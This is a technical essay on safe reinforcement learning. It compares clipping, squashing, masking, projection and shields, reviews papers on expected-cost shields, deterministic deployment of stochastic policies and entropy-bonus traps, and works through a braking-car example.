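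The effect of clipping on learning depends on the algorithm. SAC improves its policy by following the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. Moving a clipped draw slightly doesn't change the executed action, so the slope through the clip is zero for the quarter of draws that are clipped. Algorithms that instead raise the log-probability of draws that turned out well can keep using the Gaussian's own log-probabilities and treat the clip as part of the environment, which leaves the gradient correct on average.

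Squashing passes the draw through a smooth function instead, as SAC does with tanh. To keep actions between −0.8 and 0.8, the controller takes a = 0.8 tanh(u), where u is the Gaussian draw. No action lands on the limit, and the program can compute the true density by correcting for how much the function compresses each region:

ln π(a) = ln N(u) − ln[0.8(1 − tanh²u)],

where N is the Gaussian density. The entropy is then that of the executed actions. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at u = 1 but only 0.01 at u = 3, so a policy that has drifted against the limit gets a very weak signal to come back. Squashing can also distort the randomness. If u has mean zero and a standard deviation above 0.71, the density of a has two peaks, one towards each limit. A designer who makes the Gaussian very wide in order to explore gets a controller that mostly jumps between the extremes.

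A Beta distribution is confined to a finite interval by construction. Its density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to x^(p−1)(1−x)^(q−1), and the program learns p and q and rescales the result. The distribution is uniform when both parameters equal 1 and has a single peak inside the interval when both exceed 1. On the interval from 0 to 0.8, a Beta distribution can match the Gaussian's mean of 0.6 and standard deviation of 0.3 only with p = 0.25 and q = 0.08, which concentrates the probability near the two ends. Halving the standard deviation gives p = 3.25 and q = 1.08, with one peak at about 0.77. Close to a limit, a policy has to reduce its spread or move its mean away. The log-probability is smooth inside the interval, so every draw contributes to the gradient, though draws very close to an end can have very large effects.

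Truncation removes the part of the Gaussian above 0.8, which holds 25% of the probability. It raises the density by about a third everywhere in the permitted interval, which preserves the Gaussian's shape there. The average action falls to 0.47, the standard deviation to 0.22 and the entropy to −0.22.

The learning rule has to take the scaling into account. For an ordinary Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (a − 0.6)/0.3², so a draw of 0.5 counts as below average. After truncation the gradient is (a − 0.47)/0.3², and the same draw counts as above average. If 0.5 turns out well, the correct rule moves the mean up, while a program without the correction moves it down.

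### Masking, projection and shields

When the controller chooses from a list of actions, masking is the equivalent of truncation. The program sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. A projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and clipping is the simplest case. A shield checks the proposed action and blocks it if it is forbidden. Some shields then let the policy draw again, while others substitute a backup action that the designer trusts.

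These choices matter even when the permitted set is the same. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and its policy chooses among five braking levels with equal probability. The two weakest levels are forbidden. In the table, the shield's backup action is full braking.

| Braking (m/s²) | Original policy | Masking | Projection | Shield with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
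| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 3.75 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Projection and the shield are formally equally safe and leave the same entropy, but they lead to very different behaviour. Projection puts 60% of the probability on braking at 2.5 m/s², the weakest level that still counts as safe. After a tenth of a second at that level, the car has 6 mm more than its stopping distance, and full braking is the only one of the five levels still permitted. After a tenth of a second of full braking, it has a metre more than its stopping distance.

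The methods also affect learning differently. Masking removes the scores of the forbidden actions from the formula, so the program learns nothing about those actions in that state and compares the remaining ones as usual. A projection or a backup action makes several draws lead to the same result. If coasting and braking at 1.25 m/s² are both replaced by braking at 2.5 m/s², the program receives identical rewards for all three and cannot learn from them to prefer the permitted one.

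### Random draws from predictive control

This is easy for a single action or a short list, but harder when the permitted set has many dimensions and a complicated boundary. Gros and Zanon addressed that problem in 2019 for model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints, carries out the first action, and plans again at the next step. A robust version plans for several models at once, chosen to cover the possible disturbances, and the first action has to work for all of them.

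Such a planner is deterministic. To improve it with a learning method for stochastic policies, Gros and Zanon needed random actions that stayed in the permitted set, and the gradient of their log-probability. One option was to draw from a Gaussian around the planned action and redraw until the result was permitted, which produces a truncated Gaussian. In the example with a limit of 0.8, this takes 1.3 draws on average. If only 1% of the Gaussian's probability lay in the permitted set, it would take 100 draws on average, and each check requires solving an optimisation problem. Correcting the gradient is harder still, because for a complicated set the program can only estimate the correction by further sampling.

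They also considered a softmax over the cost of the best plan that begins with each action. A barrier term makes the cost rise to infinity at the edge of the permitted set, so forbidden actions have zero probability. The gradient is straightforward, but drawing a single action can require solving the planning problem many times.

Their preferred method adds a random linear term to the planner's objective, instead of disturbing its output, and solves the planning problem once. The solution satisfies the constraints whatever the value of the random term. For example, if a one-dimensional planner minimises ½(a − 0.6)² + d·a with a no higher than 0.8, where d is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3, the action follows exactly the clipped Gaussian distribution, including the lump of probability at 0.8. Many values of d lead to the same action, so the program can't work back from the action to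 its probability.

Gros and Zanon therefore replace the hard limit with a barrier of strength τ. With τ = 0.01, draws that would have been 1.0 and 1.2 without the limit become about 0.76 and 0.78. Each disturbance now gives a different action, and the program can calculate the density and its gradient without extra sampling. As τ shrinks, probability again concentrates near the limit.

They work out the safe construction in detail only for linear models, and consider extending it to nonlinear models possible but more complex. A companion paper covers deterministic policies. The approach shows that the permitted set and the learning method can't be designed separately, because a filter that doesn't compromise safety may still leave the learner without a usable gradient.

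### Does a projection belong to the environment or to the policy?

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared two ways of handling that difficulty. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of the raw action. The second makes the projection the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns the value of the projected action and the gradient passes back through the projection. For the same raw policy, both methods carry out the same actions.

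Both versions lose information because many raw actions lead to the same filtered one. With a limit of 0.8, raw actions of 0.9 and 3 both become 0.8 and earn the same reward. When actions have several dimensions, the same happens to all raw actions that lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

A filter can project a whole line of forbidden actions onto the same permitted action. When the filter belongs to the environment, a perfect critic assigns the same value to every action on that line, so it provides no gradient to move the policy back towards the permitted set. When the filter belongs to the policy, the critic evaluates only permitted actions, but the gradient along the line is still lost because the projection's derivative is zero there. At a corner of the set, where several constraints meet, the derivative is zero in more than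 one direction. The two cases differ in practice because a real critic is never perfect. In the first case, the critic's errors can leave some slope along the line that happens to help, but in the second, the projection's derivative is exactly zero.

The best achievable value is provably the same in both versions. For stochastic policies trained with an algorithm such as A2C, whose critic estimates only the value of each state, the two versions also provably make identical updates at every step if they start from the same parameters. The analysis doesn't cover SAC, so it leaves open how projection interacts with an entropy bonus.

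The versions give different results when the policies are deterministic. Markgraf and colleagues trained such policies with the TD3 algorithm on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in position, steering a point mass past three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and evaluated each trained policy on ten seeds.

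They also tested remedies for aliasing. In the environment version, they reduced the reward by a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the raw and filtered actions. In the policy version, they either added this distance directly to the training loss or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The loss depends only on the current action and can move it only as far as the boundary, while the penalty critic can move it inside. The table gives average returns (higher is better), using the best tested setting for each remedy.

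| Task | In the environment | In the policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the environment version was clearly better on three tasks, as the theory suggests, but adding one let the policy version match or outperform it. The comparison slightly favours the policy version, because its column shows the best of two remedies at four strengths each, while the penalty column shows the best of only four strengths. Returns varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on the obstacle task. Training through the projection took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. The environment version looks like the sensible starting point for most engineers.

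The penalty can make performance worse. With A2C on the obstacle task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, the strongest penalty lowered the average return from −19 to −56. On the pendulum, a mild penalty raised the average return from −177 to −25, and adding the distance to the loss raised it to about −7.

Markgraf and colleagues also counted how often the filter changed an action. On the quadrotor, the plain environment version needed about 194 corrections per run after training, and the strongest penalty reduced this to 46. A policy that relies on its filter this heavily isn't a safe controller on its own. Because the policy never ran without the filter, removing the filter after training leaves an untested controller, and the entropy of the raw policy doesn't measure how random the executed actions were.

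The guarantee comes from the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues assume the set is convex, so the nearest permitted action is unique. For three of the tasks, they use a model and a known bound on the disturbances to check that every state the system could reach next is in a set where it can stay forever. For the obstacle task, they use a simpler set of collision-free actions.

### Rewarding entropy inside a hard limit

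A method can combine the two views by rewarding entropy while forbidding dangerous actions outright. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method for programs that learn from both recorded data and new experience. An external rule classifies each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. A learner maximises reward plus weighted entropy, ignoring the rule, and a guardian projects each proposed action onto the permitted set before the system executes it.

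When the program updates its value estimates, however, it masks the forbidden actions instead of projecting them. In the braking table, for the same policy, masking gives each of the three permitted levels a third of the probability, while projection gives the weakest of them 60%. The critic therefore estimates the value of a controller that brakes harder, on average, than the one on the road. The update formula, as printed, also subtracts the entropy term that the objective adds.

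The entropy bonus has the same weakness here as it does with clipping. It rewards randomness that the guardian removes, because the policy update computes entropy over all of the learner's actions, including forbidden ones. Computing the bonus over the masked distribution would avoid this.

Cai and colleagues prove that value estimates converge when the program considers only permitted actions. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, with at least one permitted action in every state, and leaves out the entropy term. It also takes the safety rule as given, so the guardian does not block an action that makes failure inevitable if the rule permits it.

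Across 26 Atari video games, the method achieved a higher average score than nine other methods. Removing only the masked value updates lowered the score on Qbert from 17,464 to 13,478, which supports the idea that a critic should take the filter into account. The results are weaker evidence about safety. On Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the next best method. A complete rule and an active guardian would have prevented any violation, so either the rule missed some violations or the test measured the policy without its guardian. Atari actions are also joystick moves and button presses, which have no natural distance between them, so "nearest permitted action" means little. A robot or vehicle would be a much better test.

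### A shield that works on average

A hard limit can be too strict when the designer accepts some risk. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that limits the expected cost of a policy instead of the cost of each action. The full version of the paper motivates this with a small decision problem in which the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy within this limit chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5. A classic shield would block the higher-cost action and lose the reward.

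ProSh gives the controller a running budget for future expected cost. A critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The policy proposes probabilities for its actions and assigns each action a share of the budget, which must be at least the critic's estimate. If the average share exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Leaving out discounting, the weight on that action is

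λ = (t − x)/(t − m),

where t is the average share that the policy proposes, x is the budget, and m is the lowest estimated cost. If the policy proposes 0.8, the budget is 0.5 and the safest action costs nothing, then λ is 0.375. The controller follows its original policy 62.5% of the time, takes the safest action otherwise, and has an expected cost of 0.5. After each step, the program updates the budget for the new state.

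The shield adjusts the whole distribution before an action is drawn, so it can raise or lower the policy's entropy. Mixing a safe action into a deterministic policy makes it more random, while a large λ makes a random policy more predictable. The mixing formula is differentiable and the program passes the gradient through it, so training accounts for how the policy's proposals change the shield's response.

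ProSh needs no model of the system, but its guarantee depends on the critic:

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget, Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, that bound is useless. Keeping the extra term below 0.01 would require the critic to be accurate to 0.00005 everywhere. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues cite results under which the error shrinks to zero with enough training, but a robot that learns on real hardware needs the guarantee most at the start, when the critic is at its worst. Their proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

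Hamel-de le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks with three seeds each. Its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary. On the hardest tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but its costs exceeded the limit once the spread between seeds was included. Another method, PPO-Saute, was safe on those tasks but earned almost no reward.

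These are good results for an expected-cost constraint, but such a constraint still allows individual runs to fail. In ProSh's small example, the policy takes the higher-cost action in half of all runs. That may be acceptable when the cost represents machine wear or minor overheating, but not when it represents a collision.

### When the model is wrong

A guarantee that holds with probability one depends on the permitted set being correct. Gros and Zanon assume that the error in the model's prediction of the next state always stays within a known, bounded set. When designers estimate this set from data, they can check that it contains every error observed so far, but the next error may fall outside it. Gros and Zanon state that only an infinitely large and sufficiently informative dataset would ensure safety. With finite data, the probability of safety is below one, and they leave open how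 to calculate it. If the disturbances are Gaussian, the assumption fails because no bounded set contains all their possible values.

Small errors matter most when a controller uses the full permitted set. Suppose the car at 41 m brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, as the permitted set allows, and then brakes as hard as it can. If its brakes deliver at most 4.95 m/s² instead of 5, it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. With the same fault, it would have stopped 0.6 m short of the obstacle if it had braked fully from 41 m. A designer can allow for weak brakes by computing the permitted set for a maximum of only 4.5 m/s². The car then needs 44.4 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the controller has to start braking earlier. This margin reduces performance somewhat on every run in which the brakes work properly.

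A disturbance outside the assumed range can also leave the system with no permitted action. At 39 m and 20 m/s, the car's permitted set is empty, so masking would divide by zero and a projection has nothing to project onto. Markgraf and colleagues restrict their analysis to states where the set isn't empty, and Cai and colleagues assume that it never is. In the equivalent case, where the budget is smaller than the lowest estimated cost, ProSh takes the action with that cost. For the car this would be full braking, which no longer prevents the collision but makes it much less severe.

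## The view that randomness is for training and should be switched off

Many engineers train a stochastic policy but deploy a deterministic version, which always takes the action at the centre of the learned distribution, so that the controller can't pick a bad action by chance. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, call this common practice. They think stochastic controllers typically don't meet the reliability, safety and traceability requirements of self-driving cars, industrial plants and robots.

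A deterministic controller is more reliable in the sense that it always responds to the same state in the same way, so a test result still applies when that state recurs. It is safer because no unlucky draw can replace a sound action with a fatal one. Its actions are also easier to trace after an accident. If a car braked at 2 m/s² from 60 m, an engineer can feed the logged distance and speed back into the controller and check whether it gives the same action. With a stochastic policy that chooses 2 m/s² a fifth of the time, the engineer also needs a record of the random draw.

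None of this makes the rule itself good. A deterministic controller that brakes too late does so every time.

### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

Montenegro and colleagues treat a stochastic policy as a deterministic rule μ_θ(s) with added noise, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. The noise has an average of zero, and σ measures its typical size in each dimension. It can enter in two places:

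- With action noise, the controller takes the action μ_θ(s) + z and draws a new z at every step.
- With parameter noise, the program draws z once, at the start of a run, and follows the rule μ_{θ+z} until the run ends.

Action noise and parameter noise give the same deterministic controller when σ is set to zero, but the training runs can be very different. Suppose a car's rule is to brake at a constant 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, which stops it in 50 m, and the obstacle is 60 m away. With action noise of standard deviation 0.5 m/s², high and low draws largely cancel over the 50 steps, and the stopping distance varies by only about a metre. With parameter noise of the same size, the car keeps one braking level for the whole run. Any level below 3.33 m/s² ends in a collision, which happens in about 9% of runs.

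Action noise is more of a concern than parameter noise where a single step can decide the outcome, because each step there draws new noise. Parameter noise also makes training accidents easier to trace, since each run follows one fixed rule that an engineer can replay.

Learning with action noise is harder over long runs, because the program has to identify which of many random draws led to a good result. Parameter noise uses one draw per run, but the program has to search a larger space. For example, a linear rule that maps ten sensor readings to four motors has four action dimensions but 40 parameters.

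### How much the return can change

Let J_D(θ) be the average return of the noiseless rule and J_A(θ) that of the same rule with action noise. Montenegro and colleagues prove that

|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ L √d σ,

where d is the number of action dimensions and L measures how sensitive the return is to the actions. If every action in a run shifts by at most x, the average return changes by at most Lx. The noise shifts each action by at most √d σ on average, which gives the bound. With L = 10, four action dimensions and σ = 0.1, the two returns differ by at most 10 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

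The loss relative to the best deterministic policy can be twice the loss from switching off the noise. Training selects the policy that does best with noise, and it may pass over the best deterministic policy because that policy can lose up to 2 points when noise is added. The selected policy may then lose up to another 2 points when the noise is switched off. The total loss is therefore at most 2L√d σ, or 4 points in this example. For parameter noise, the bounds have the same form, with d replaced by the number of parameters and L by the return's sensitivity to them.

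A small example shows why the bound can't be much tighter. Suppose a controller makes one decision, and the reward peaks at 1 when the action is 0. The reward falls with a slope of 10 below 0 and a slope of 5 above it. The noise is uniform between −0.087 and 0.087, so σ = 0.05. Draws on the steep side lose more reward, so the best noisy policy centres its actions at 0.029 instead of 0. When the noise is switched off, the controller always chooses 0.029 and earns 0.86 instead of 1. Montenegro and colleagues extend this example to any number of dimensions and obtain a loss of at least 0.28 L√d σ. With L = 10, d = 4 and σ = 0.1, the largest possible loss therefore lies between 0.56 and 4.

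L = 10 assumes a forgiving task. The paper's general formula for L contains the term 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the other constants equal 1, L is 10,100 and the bound on the gap is 2,020. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can't exceed 200 and the bound is useless.

The theorem also concerns only the average return. If a crash deducts 100 points, a 2-point gap in the average could reflect a difference of two percentage points in how often the controller crashes.

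### Why low noise makes learning slow

The bounds suggest training with very little noise, but that makes it hard to tell which actions helped. For Gaussian noise, the program estimates how to adjust the rule by multiplying returns by z/σ² and averaging over many runs. When σ is small, the draws barely affect the return, while dividing by σ² magnifies every other source of variation. The variance of the estimate can grow as 1/σ², so cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01 can require 100 times as many runs for the same precision. Learning may also get stuck on a poor rule because the program never tries anything very different.

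Montenegro and colleagues prove that, with fixed noise, the number of runs needed grows as ε⁻³, where ε is the allowed shortfall in return, so halving ε takes eight times as many runs. A further error of up to 3L√d σ remains, which is 6 in the example. To limit this error to ε/2, they set σ = ε/(6L√d), or about 0.008 for a shortfall of 1. The number of runs then grows as ε⁻⁵ if the dynamics, reward and rule are all smooth, and as ε⁻⁷ under weaker conditions. They offer this as proof that learning a good deterministic policy is possible, but don't recommend the formula for setting σ in practice.

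Much more noise worked better in their experiments. They trained linear rules for three simulated robots with noise variances from 0.01 to 100, using 200,000 runs per training and five trainings per setting. The gap between noisy and noiseless returns widened as the noise grew, as the theorem predicts, but the best noiseless controllers came from training with variances of 1 or 10. For the hopper with action noise, the best variance was 10, a standard deviation of 3.2, although its motors accept commands only between −1 and 1. When the rule's own command is zero, about three quarters of the noisy commands fall outside that range. This is harmless in a simulator, but few engineers would allow it on a real robot, and switching the noise off afterwards would not make the training any safer.

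### Meeting a cost limit without the noise

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to expected-cost constraints. Their algorithm, C-PG, is a primal-dual method, which means that it adjusts the policy and the price of breaking the limit in turn. With a single limit b, it works on the expression

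J₀(θ) + λ(J₁(θ) − b) − (ω/2)λ²,

where J₀ is the negative of the average return, J₁ is the average cost, λ is the price and ω is a small constant. Each iteration has three steps.

1. The program runs the noisy policy and estimates the slopes of the return and the cost.
2. It changes θ so as to lower the expression.
3. It changes λ by a small multiple of J₁ − b − ωλ, but never lets it fall below zero.

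The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. The ωλ term damps the swings that many primal-dual methods produce. Without damping, the average cost might alternate between 0.1 and 0.3 around a limit of 0.2. The policies would meet the limit on average, but the engineer deploys only one of them, and its average cost may be 0.3. C-PG's guarantee covers the last policy that training produces.

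Damping introduces a bias, however. The price stops changing when J₁ = b + ωλ, so a policy that needs a positive price ends up slightly over the limit. With ω = 0.01 and λ = 5, the excess is 0.05. Montenegro and colleagues show that training against a stricter limit removes it:

b′ = b − 4ε − ω‖λ*‖,

where ε is now the optimisation error and λ* is the ideal price for the undamped problem. With b = 0.2, ε = 0.01, ω = 0.01 and λ* = 2, the program should train against a limit of 0.14. The designer doesn't know λ* in advance and has to estimate it.

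Switching off the noise requires a further margin on the cost limits. The bound L√d σ applies to each average cost as well as to the return, where L is now the sensitivity of that cost to the actions. The noiseless policy is therefore certain to meet a cost limit if the noisy policy's average cost is below it by at least L√d σ. With the earlier figures, guaranteeing an average cost of at most 10 without noise would require a limit of 8 during training.

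C-PG's full guarantee is weaker than convergence to the optimal deterministic policy, which is how the paper describes it. One of its error terms is proportional to σ/ω. If σ and ω both shrink in proportion to ε, as the theory suggests, their ratio stays the same and an error remains however long training lasts. By the paper's formula, shrinking σ as ε² would remove this error, but the number of runs would grow as ε⁻¹⁰ instead of ε⁻⁸. The error term assumes the largest Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm allows, and actual multipliers may be far smaller.

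In the experiments, removing the noise usually helped policies meet the cost limit. C-PG learned one task, a linear control problem with 50 steps per run and a cost limit of 0.9, from 600,000 runs with a noise variance of 0.001. Switching off the action noise lowered the cost enough for the deterministic policies to meet the limit consistently. In a second test on the same kind of task, with a limit of 0.2, the strongest damping (ω = 0.01) biased the noisy policies' costs. The action-noise policy always stayed below the limit once its noise was removed, while removing parameter noise changed almost nothing. On a simulated swimmer and hopper, with variances from 0.01 to 1, the cost difference between noisy and noiseless policies grew with the noise. Each setting was trained five times.

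The costs in these robot and linear tasks depend on the control actions, so noise in the actions tends to add to them directly. If the cost is the sum of squared commands, noise of 0.1 on each of four motors adds 0.04 per step, or 4 over 100 steps, even if the robot moves exactly as before. Removing the noise would lower such a cost almost automatically. It would not necessarily lower a collision cost, which these tests didn't include.

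### Learning a deterministic policy directly

Another approach is to train the deterministic rule itself. The deterministic policy gradient, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2014, adjusts θ to move the chosen action in the direction that raises a critic's estimate. If the critic rates braking at 3.2 m/s² higher than braking at 3.0 m/s² in some state, the update makes the rule brake slightly harder there. DDPG and TD3 are widely used neural-network versions.

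The deployed rule contains no noise, but data collection usually does, because a critic can evaluate only actions similar to those in its data. The program therefore learns about a noiseless controller from runs of a noisy one, which visits different states. Montenegro and colleagues point out that the method largely ignores this mismatch, which makes the method hard to analyse, and that DDPG is very sensitive to its settings. Convergence proofs for a version with no noise at all make the demanding assumption that the deterministic rule explores widely enough by itself.

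Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, learn a deterministic policy under a cost limit. With finitely many states and actions, requiring a deterministic policy can rule out the best solution. In ProSh's small example, the best solution is an even mixture of two actions. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

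Neither drawback necessarily applies when states vary continuously and no exact state has a positive probability. A policy can then use the state in place of a coin toss. For example, a car could take one action when the third decimal of its distance is even and the other when it is odd, which would come very close to an even mixture. Rozada and colleagues use earlier results of this kind to show that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of average reward and cost that stochastic ones can. A rule like the car's is deterministic by definition, but an engineer could trace its decisions only from a log that kept every decimal.

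Their algorithm, D-PGPD, replaces the action π(s) in each state with the action a that maximises

A(s,a) − ‖a − π(s)‖²/(2η).

Here A is the estimated advantage of a over the current action, counting reward, weighted cost and a small penalty for large actions. The second term keeps the change in action small, and the method updates the weight on cost at the same time. The convergence proof assumes that action values have a single peak, apart from small departures that the penalty can smooth out. This assumption holds for linear systems with quadratic costs, but fails for a car that can steer left or right around an obstacle and cannot go straight ahead.

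The table compares how fast the proven training requirements grow. The factors describe upper bounds under different assumptions, so they don't show which method is faster in practice.

| Method | Runs needed for error ε | Factor when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, with an error from the noise remaining | ε⁻³ | 8 |
| Noise reduced with ε, smooth task | ε⁻⁵ | 32 |
| Noise reduced with ε, weaker conditions | ε⁻⁷ | 128 |
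| C-PG, with a constant error remaining | ε⁻⁸ | 256 |
| D-PGPD without a known model | ε⁻¹⁸ | about 262,000 |

Montenegro and colleagues object that D-PGPD depends entirely on the environment's randomness for exploration. This overstates the problem for the version in the last row, which draws starting states and first actions from a distribution the designer chooses. But that version needs a simulator that can start in any state, so it could hardly learn on a physical robot.

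Rozada and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a target under a speed constraint. D-PGPD's oscillations died down over 40,000 iterations, and it settled on a policy that met the constraint. An older dual method earned a similar reward but kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. In the 2025 paper's repeat of this test, C-PG converged faster than D-PGPD and kept to the limit better. However, C-PG trained on 100-step runs without discounting, while D-PGPD used 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so their results aren't directly comparable.

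### Noise that varies and rules that get stuck

The theory of switching off the noise assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every state. SAC doesn't meet this condition because its network can set a different spread in each state. The bound on the gap still holds if σ stands for the largest spread in any state, since the proof already allows for the worst state. The learning guarantees don't extend to SAC. They also require σ to stay fixed during training, because a constant in the proofs can grow without limit as the noise shrinks. Those guarantees therefore don't cover the pendulum tests, in which Massiani and colleagues removed SAC's noise.

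Learning also has to reach a good rule in the first place. The proofs assume gradient domination:

J* − J(θ) ≤ α‖∇J(θ)‖ + β,

where J* is the best achievable return and ∇J is the slope of the return with respect to the parameters. A rule far below the best must then have a noticeable slope, so the program can't get stuck more than β below it. Linear rules for linear systems with quadratic costs meet this condition, but a neural network controlling a robot may not. If every small change to a motionless hopper's policy makes it fall, the slope can vanish although much better policies exist. β then has to be large, and the guarantee means little. For C-PG, the condition must hold for every combination of reward and priced cost that can arise in training.

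### Contacts and cliff edges

The most doubtful assumption for a physical system is that L is moderate. To derive L from the dynamics, Montenegro and colleagues assume that a small change of action changes the log-probability of every possible next state only slightly. Deterministic dynamics violate this assumption even when they are smooth, because a slightly different action leads with certainty to a different state. The bound on the gap may still hold for such systems, since it needs only a finite L, but L must then be derived another way.

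L can be very large where a robot touches an object. If lowering a gripper by one more millimetre tips over a cup and loses 100 points, L is at least 100,000 points per metre. With four action dimensions and noise of one millimetre, the bound is then at least 200 points, twice the loss from tipping the cup.

No finite L works at a cliff edge. The car in the earlier example, at 41 m and 20 m/s, stays in the feasible region only if it brakes at about 2.48 m/s² or harder. If its rule brakes at 2.4 m/s² and the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the car leaves the region about 57% of the time with the noise and every time without it. If the rule brakes at 2.6 m/s² instead, the car leaves the region 41% of the time with the noise and never without it. Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily narrow these gaps, because the percentages are the same with a tenth of the noise and a rule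 ten times closer to the limit.

Training with noise can still make the rule keep its distance from such an edge, as in the cliff-walking task. In the example with the lopsided peak, the best noisy policy moved towards the gentle side by a third of the noise's reach. If the steep side were nine times as steep as the gentle one, the same calculation would give four fifths, and for a sheer drop it approaches the full reach. Under the theorem, this shift counts as lost return, but beside a cliff it is a safety margin that remains when the noise is switched off. Reducing the noise during training, the theory's recommended way to approach the best deterministic return, shrinks that margin, as does annealing the temperature.

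## Whether rewarding randomness leads away from failure or towards it

An entropy bonus rewards a controller for acting randomly, so it favours states in which many actions are about equally good. Near a cliff, these are the safe states away from the edge. But after an irrecoverable mistake, every action may be equally bad, so the policy can act at random there too and still collect the bonus. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, argue that this can lead a controller into failure. Their paper is the strongest evidence against the view that entropy bonuses steer controllers away from failure.

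### A narrow good state and a roomy bad one

In their toy problem, a controller chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every second number loses 1 point. A controller that can keep its second number between −0.1 and 0.1 should always choose the good state.

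With an entropy bonus, the value of a state is α ln ∫ exp(q(a)/α) da, where q(a) is the value of action a and the integral runs over all actions. At α = 1 this gives

good state: ln(0.2e + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

bad state: ln(2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31.

The winning actions in the good state cover a width of only 0.2, while the actions available in the bad state cover the full width of 2, so the learner prefers the bad state. The paper's appendix gives the states' values as −0.603 and −0.304, after multiplying by the discount factor of 0.99.

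The exact optimal policy under this objective enters the bad state in 57% of runs. SAC's Gaussian policy has a single peak, which settled in the middle of the bad half, and Zhang and colleagues say that almost all runs then ended badly. The appendix gives values of −1.70 and −0.49 for the Gaussian policies that SAC learned in the two later states. The printed means and spreads imply values of about −1.20 and −0.31 instead, but the bad state has the higher value in both cases.

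Another controller, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves its policy in small steps using only fresh data.

More training would not correct SAC's choice. The values of −0.61 and −0.31 are exact, so more data or a larger network would only bring the learner's estimates closer to them. The error comes from the objective, so the designer has to change the temperature or the rewards to fix it.

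### Adding a trap to another problem

Zhang and colleagues then prove that their construction, the entropy bifurcation extension, can add such a trap to other control problems with continuous actions. It alters one chosen state in five steps.

1. Put a gate, which is a new intermediate state, in front of every state that can follow the chosen one.
2. At each gate, let one interval of actions continue to the original next state and let another interval lead to a dead end, where the run stops.
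3. Add a reward for continuing that makes up for the extra step of discounting. As long as the dead end is worth less, an ordinary learner values the gate exactly as it valued the state behind it.
4. Adjust the widths of the two intervals and the reward at the dead end until the gate's value, including entropy, reaches a chosen number.
5. Choose these numbers so that the softmax formula produces the policy you want at the altered state, while the state's own overall value stays the same. The policy elsewhere then doesn't change.

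Suppose one gate leads to a state worth 10 and another to a state worth 8. At the first gate, actions in an interval of width 0.01 continue to the better state, and actions in an interval of width 1 lead to a dead end worth 0. At α = 1, this gate is worth ln(0.01e¹⁰ + 1), or about 5.4. The second gate has the same dead end but a continuing interval of width 1, so it is worth about 8. Ignoring discounting, the entropy-trained policy is about 13 times as likely to take the worse route as the better one. An ordinary learner takes the better route and collects 10.

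The theorem states that the best ordinary policy stays the same while the best entropy-regularised policy at the chosen state can follow any distribution. This holds in full only if the actions lead to different next states. Each gate belongs to a next state, so two actions with the same reward and the same next state keep equal probabilities whatever the gates do. Where the condition is met, altering every state could make the entropy-trained controller copy the worst policy available. The theorem does not show how often real machines contain such traps.

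A separate experiment supports the idea that rewarding entropy works less well when few actions are good. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a paper on training language models, tested an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. Rewarding entropy helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when fewer than five were.

### Where SAC failed and where it won

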